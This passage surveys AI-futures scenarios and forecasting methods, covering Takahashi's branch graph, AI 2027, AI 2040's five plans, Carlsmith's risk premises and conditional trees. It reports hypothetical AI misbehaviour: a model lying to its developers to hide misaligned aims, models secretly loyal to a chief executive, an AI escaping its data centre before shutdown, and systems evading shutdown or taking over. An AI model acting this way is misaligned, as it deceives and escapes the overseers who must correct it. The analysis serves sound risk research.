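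Others think people can affect the distant future only by preventing extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill thinks this position is inconsistent. If humans died out, he guesses, there would be a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilisation behind, run by the AI systems. Anyone who says that extinction or takeover would make the long run worse is already comparing different civilisations, and could compare different human governments in the same way. He estimates that uncertainty about how well the future will go will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He offers no calculation for this, so the estimate is best read as a statement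 of how important he thinks the subject is.

In the most immediate version of the problem, a small group uses AI to take over a country. *Here Are The Pathways* calls this threat convincing but neglected, with little empirical work so far. The model could be secretly loyal to the person who trained it, or developers could have successfully aligned it with bad values. Better alignment methods would not prevent the second case, and would help whoever controlled the model keep it obedient.

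One proposed defence is to audit models for hidden loyalties before anyone relies on them. The White House accord requires outside auditors, but Baker Botts lists the threats covered by the accord's controls as cyber, biological and chemical. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a model that was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

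## How scenarios and forecasts model branch points

A fork in a diagram of the future can stand for a decision, a chance event or a fact that nobody knows yet. People can try to influence a decision, but they can only investigate an unknown fact, such as whether machines can ever match people at most tasks, and prepare for both answers.

### Takahashi's graph

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, presented a graph in 2018 that consists mostly of unknown facts. In the English translation, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), it leads from the present to four outcomes:

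- **Upper bound:** machines never learn to operate without human instructions.
- **Ecosystem:** many autonomous systems depend on one another, and people rely on them too heavily to switch them off, but none can become good enough to take over.
- **Multipolar:** one system could in principle take over, but treaties or rivals prevent it.
- **Singleton:** one system gains a decisive strategic advantage.

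Six constraints determine which outcome the world reaches. The first two are whether machines can act autonomously and whether they can improve their own design. The next two are physical limits on how little energy a calculation can use and how quickly better hardware can be built and tested. The fifth is how far ahead of its rivals a system must be to dominate them. The last is distance. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a system spread around the world reacts more slowly than one in a single building.

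If machines never become autonomous, the world stays at the upper bound. A singleton emerges only if one system overcomes or avoids all six constraints. Takahashi thinks the fifth is especially hard, because the work needed to predict a rival's moves often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra variable doubles the work, a system with a thousand times its rival's computing power can handle only about ten more variables. But he allows that a system might gain a temporary advantage by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up.

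That lucky advantage is a branch point in the full sense because a small cause has a lasting effect, whereas the laws of physics already settle most of the other forks. Takahashi also assumes that somebody will build any technology that is physically possible and profitable, and that it will then spread. These assumptions build convergence into the graph and leave little for people to decide, apart from treaties and whether designers can limit a system's tendency to acquire resources. He defines a decisive advantage strictly, requiring the system to have an answer to every possible move by its opponents. A weaker system could still win if its opponents didn't find their best moves.

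### AI 2027's single choice

*AI 2027* has a single fork, which is a decision. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, so his team wanted to follow one story to the end.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its AI research in 2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their best system has lied to them about research that could have exposed its misaligned aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system or go back to a weaker one. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, China is only a few months behind, and the committee's members would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

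In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, which mostly uses its power well.

The team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. They added the other ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The two endings therefore don't have equal support, although a reader who sees two buttons on a web page could easily assume the endings are equally likely.

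Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks only the race ending is realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he writes that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that political leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in that ending, and expects a country that went back to a weaker model to fall behind its rival. He adds that the misaligned system might have read *AI 2027*, in which case it would know that a committee could shut it down and might escape from its data centre first.

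Harms also finds the story too smooth. A writer who always chooses the most plausible next step leaves out wars, scandals and new laws, each of which is unlikely but some of which will happen. Suppose a story has twelve steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. In the most likely sequence, every step takes two months and the story takes two years, but this has only a 0.2% chance of happening. The average time is 3.6 years. Similarly, when he wrote, the most likely date for artificial general intelligence on prediction markets was late 2027, but the median was 2031.

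Harms accepts that the slowdown ending was never meant to be realistic, which partly answers the objection. The story's pace has been fairly accurate. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's article about the team's next scenario, the team judged in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed it had predicted. That is good evidence about the trends before the fork, but it can't show what a committee would decide or whether slowing down would work.

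A single choice makes the story clear. Readers can see who decides, what they know and what they stand to lose, and two changed votes would reverse the result. But it distracts from the earlier decisions that made the vote so hard. If OpenBrain had protected its models from theft, China might have been further behind. If the company had kept its models' reasoning readable, the researchers might have caught the lying earlier, and a committee whose members had less to lose might not have hesitated.

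Focusing on the choice also makes it easy to overlook how much has to go right afterwards. In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers must make breakthroughs, the new monitoring must work, the government must hold its merged project together, China's AI must accept a deal, and the committee must use its power well. If each had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of all five would be about 33%. A vote to slow down could therefore be necessary for a good outcome but usually not lead to one.

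### AI 2040's five plans

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, as a sequel to *AI 2027*. It recommends a policy, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. *AI 2040* also moves the main decision from a company's committee to a new American president, who takes office in 2029 after an election dominated by AI. In its scenario, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

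The president has five options. The most important difference between them is whether the United States makes a deal with China that lets each country check what the other is doing. Plans A and S depend on such a deal, while Plans B, C and D proceed without one.

**Plan A**, which the team recommends, is a verified slowdown. The two countries count each other's chips and pause training while they install monitoring equipment. Research resumes in 2030, but slowly and almost entirely in public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035 development pauses with AI at the level of top human experts, and nobody moves on to superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted this development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

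**Plan S** stands for "shut it all down". It needs the same kind of deal, but freezes AI capabilities for years or indefinitely.

**Plan B** is to fight China. As Hamamoto describes it, the president merges the leading American laboratories into one project and sabotages China's, by cyberattack or physical force. The longer lead gives the project more time to work on safety.

Under **Plan C**, the leading American laboratory would "burn the lead" by pausing for some months to work on safety, until its competitors catch up and the race resumes.

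**Plan D** is to keep racing, with as little as 1% of resources going to safety.

The team refers readers of Plan C to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and readers of Plan D to the race ending. Those two endings were once the only futures the team presented, but they now correspond to two of five plans, which are not the best two.

Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates of what would follow if the United States tried each plan from early 2029, and the range of odds that five of the authors give to each plan being the one that happens:

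| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

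Plan S has no such estimates. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

Even rough figures like these can help show where effort might do the most good. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points. Moving 25 points from Plan D to Plan C with domestic regulation would raise it by 5. A campaign for domestic regulation could therefore do as much good as one for an international deal if it were about two and a half times as likely to succeed. Kokotajlo has moved in this direction and now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an 80,000 Hours interview with him.

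The estimates vary with the wording of the question. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Hamamoto reports that the authors put the chance of a misaligned takeover alone at 19–30% under the same plan. In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025), who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, put takeover risk at 7% for a ten-year international slowdown and 75% for a world that made almost no effort.

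### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040* attracted many objections, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many improbable things had to go right, but he decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz answers that any real history contains unlikely events, so a scenario without them would be even less believable. That is true, but it doesn't make the particular events in Plan A more likely. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the draft, said readers can't easily tell which events the team recommends and which it only expects.

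The team argues in its defence that writing out a policy in detail exposes its weaknesses. They call this "scenario scrutiny" and think most AI policy proposals would fail it. But they exempted America from part of the test. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they plausibly would. The scenario is therefore more useful for judging what a deal might lead to than for judging whether an American president would propose one.

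A diagram with five separate branches also leaves out the possibility that a country starts with one plan and later switches to another. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, as doubting that Plan A would work as written. But Soares thinks attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance.

The choice between those two plans depends largely on how long a deal would last. Larsen's team fears that a shutdown would eventually collapse and leave the world with the same race and less progress on safety. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting 25.

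Much would also depend on what people did while the deal held. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objects that Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding, so if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with much more computing power than before. This commenter would rather reduce the number of chips. Another commenter criticises Plan A's openness because nobody can make published research secret again. Plan A tries to keep progress reversible by putting new data centres where a rival could destroy them, but that works only for hardware.

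One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that none of the five plans has the government simply take over the AI companies, which could be a popular promise in an election about AI. Plan B comes close by putting the merged laboratories under the president, but combines this with attacks on China. A government could take control of the laboratories without attacking China, and the diagram has no branch for that.

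### Five European scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers a wider range of outcomes in less depth. Its five scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario splits into two endings.

In the "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of good training data slows progress, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and people spend the following years finding good uses for existing technology. In the other, the attempt succeeds, but a competitor releases a similar model openly, somebody removes its safeguards, and cybercrime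 spreads.

This fork depends on the result of an experiment, which nobody in the story can choose. A government could still prepare, for instance by strengthening the defences of hospitals and small firms before the result is known, which would help in both endings. The scenarios are meant to let officials test policies against every story and keep those that work in most of them.

The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so the share that end badly is not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome. The full paper, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that combines expert consultation with a systematic search through combinations of factors. The Centre says the team also exchanged ideas with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Agreement between the Centre's scenarios and *AI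 2027* is therefore weaker evidence than if the two teams had worked separately.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that planners should cover all the early branches before working out the details of any one, because these hold the most probability. Its main example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compared four strategies and preferred one in which countries build the ability to halt AI development. By the post's count, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a reasonable start, but a plan that depends on three unlikely conditions can be worse than one that depends on ten nearly certain ones.

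### The arithmetic of several branch points

Suppose the world has to get through ten branch points and has a 0.95 chance of passing each, whatever happened at the others. The chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Although each step looks fairly safe, the chance of failing at least one is about 0.40.

If people can repair half of all failures, the risk at each step halves, so the chance of getting past each step rises to 0.975 and the chance of getting past all ten rises to 0.78.

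The steps may also share a cause. Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, and nobody knows which. In half of all possible worlds it is easy, and every step is safe. In the other half it is hard, and each step has a 0.9 chance. For someone who doesn't know which world they are in, each step still has a 0.95 chance when viewed from the start. But the chance of passing all ten is now:

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

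The result is better than 0.60 because failures are concentrated in the hard worlds, where several often occur in the same world. One failure is enough to ruin a world, so the extra ones do no further damage. Safe steps are also evidence that alignment is easy. After five of them, the probability that it is easy has risen from 50% to 63%, and the next step has a 0.96 chance of being safe.

The error from ignoring a shared cause grows with the number of steps. With fifty steps, multiplying the 0.95 chances together gives about an 8% chance of passing them all, while the two kinds of world give just over 50%. For a set of backup safety checks, by contrast, a shared cause of failure raises the overall risk. Steps can also affect one another directly. If each narrow escape makes people more complacent, the chance of passing all ten could be lower than 0.60.

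The benefit of making one step safer depends on how the risk is spread across the steps. If ten independent steps each have a 0.95 chance of going well, making one of them completely safe raises the overall chance only from 0.60 to 0.63. If instead nine steps have a 0.99 chance and the last has a 0.655 chance, the overall chance is still 0.60, but making the last step completely safe raises it to 0.91. Someone who knows only the overall chance can't tell whether there is one pivotal moment or ten moderately important ones.

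When the steps share a cause, it is often better to work on that cause than on a single step. In the example with easy and hard worlds, making one step completely safe raises the overall chance of success from 0.67 to 0.69. A discovery that raised the share of easy worlds from 50% to 60% would raise it to 0.74, because it would help at every step.

### How the structure can drive the answer

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. As *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out, nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI. So forecasters often divide the question into parts. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he estimated the chance of six things happening by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

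| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI agents that plan strategically and have advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such agents | 80% |
| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
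| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the individual probabilities can greatly change their product. If each of the six moves halfway to 100% (from 40% to 70%, for example), the product rises from 5% to 29%. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave very different probabilities for the same six premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's multiply to 0.00002%, and Soares's to at least 77%.

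Yudkowsky thinks that lists like this tend to make events look too unlikely, and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people forget to account for how each stage bears on the next. If the first few stages have happened, the next is probably likelier than it first seemed. In his view, people are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

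One surprising result can't prove that Silver's method was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But surviving the early stages of a campaign is evidence that a candidate can survive the later ones. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which in principle accounts for this dependence. In practice, it helps only if he imagined the earlier premises had come true before judging each new one. Unlike a single overall number, a list of premises also lets two people who disagree find the premise they disagree about.

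Soares argues in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that failure at any one is enough for ruin. He says the world has to be in a state where a well-meaning group with advanced AI could make it safe. Somebody has to solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisation that has the AI has to be run well enough to use it to make the world safe.

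The choice between these structures can determine a forecast when the forecaster is unsure about every part. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of six independent claims. The probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six to be true, but 98.4% if survival requires all six.

A forecaster can guard against this by working through both the conditions for catastrophe and the conditions for survival. Carlsmith's figures imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe once people have the agents and strong incentives to use them. If survival then requires the three successes on Soares's list, each needs a chance of about 97%. A reader who finds that too optimistic would need to either raise Carlsmith's estimate or explain how people could survive without all three. The second option is reasonable, since people might recover from a failure, or AI systems might turn out to be safe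 without much effort. Similarly, anyone who accepts Soares's 77% has to give Carlsmith's six premises an average probability of about 96%.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, has tried a more systematic way to find the branch points that matter, called "conditional trees". Tegan McCaslin and colleagues tested it on AI risk in a 2024 report, for which they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

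Interviewees looked for events, some as soon as 2030, that would greatly change their answer to the final question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then supposed that an event had or hadn't happened and looked for the next one that would change their answer. An event can therefore matter on one branch of a tree and be irrelevant on another. The interviews produced 75 questions, each precise enough for forecasters to score the answers later.

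Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be with and without it. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is higher when a reasonably likely answer would change the forecast a lot.

For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One possible event has a 10% chance of happening, and would raise the risk to 5.5% if it did and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Another would raise the risk to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. A simplified version of the measure is the average change in the forecast, which is 0.9 percentage points for the first event and only about 0.1 for the second. The second event is less useful to watch for, despite its larger effect, because it is so unlikely.

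For events by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025), but it depends on the judgement of eight people and measures how much they expected to change their minds, which they could have misjudged. Still, the result suggests that the AI questions that attract the most forecasters aren't the most informative about extinction.

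Even well-chosen questions may not settle the larger dispute. In another 2024 study, the Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks discussing their differences. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the most useful questions they found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

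The two groups were much closer about the long run. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the dangerous branch points would come, and whether people would have time to adjust before then.
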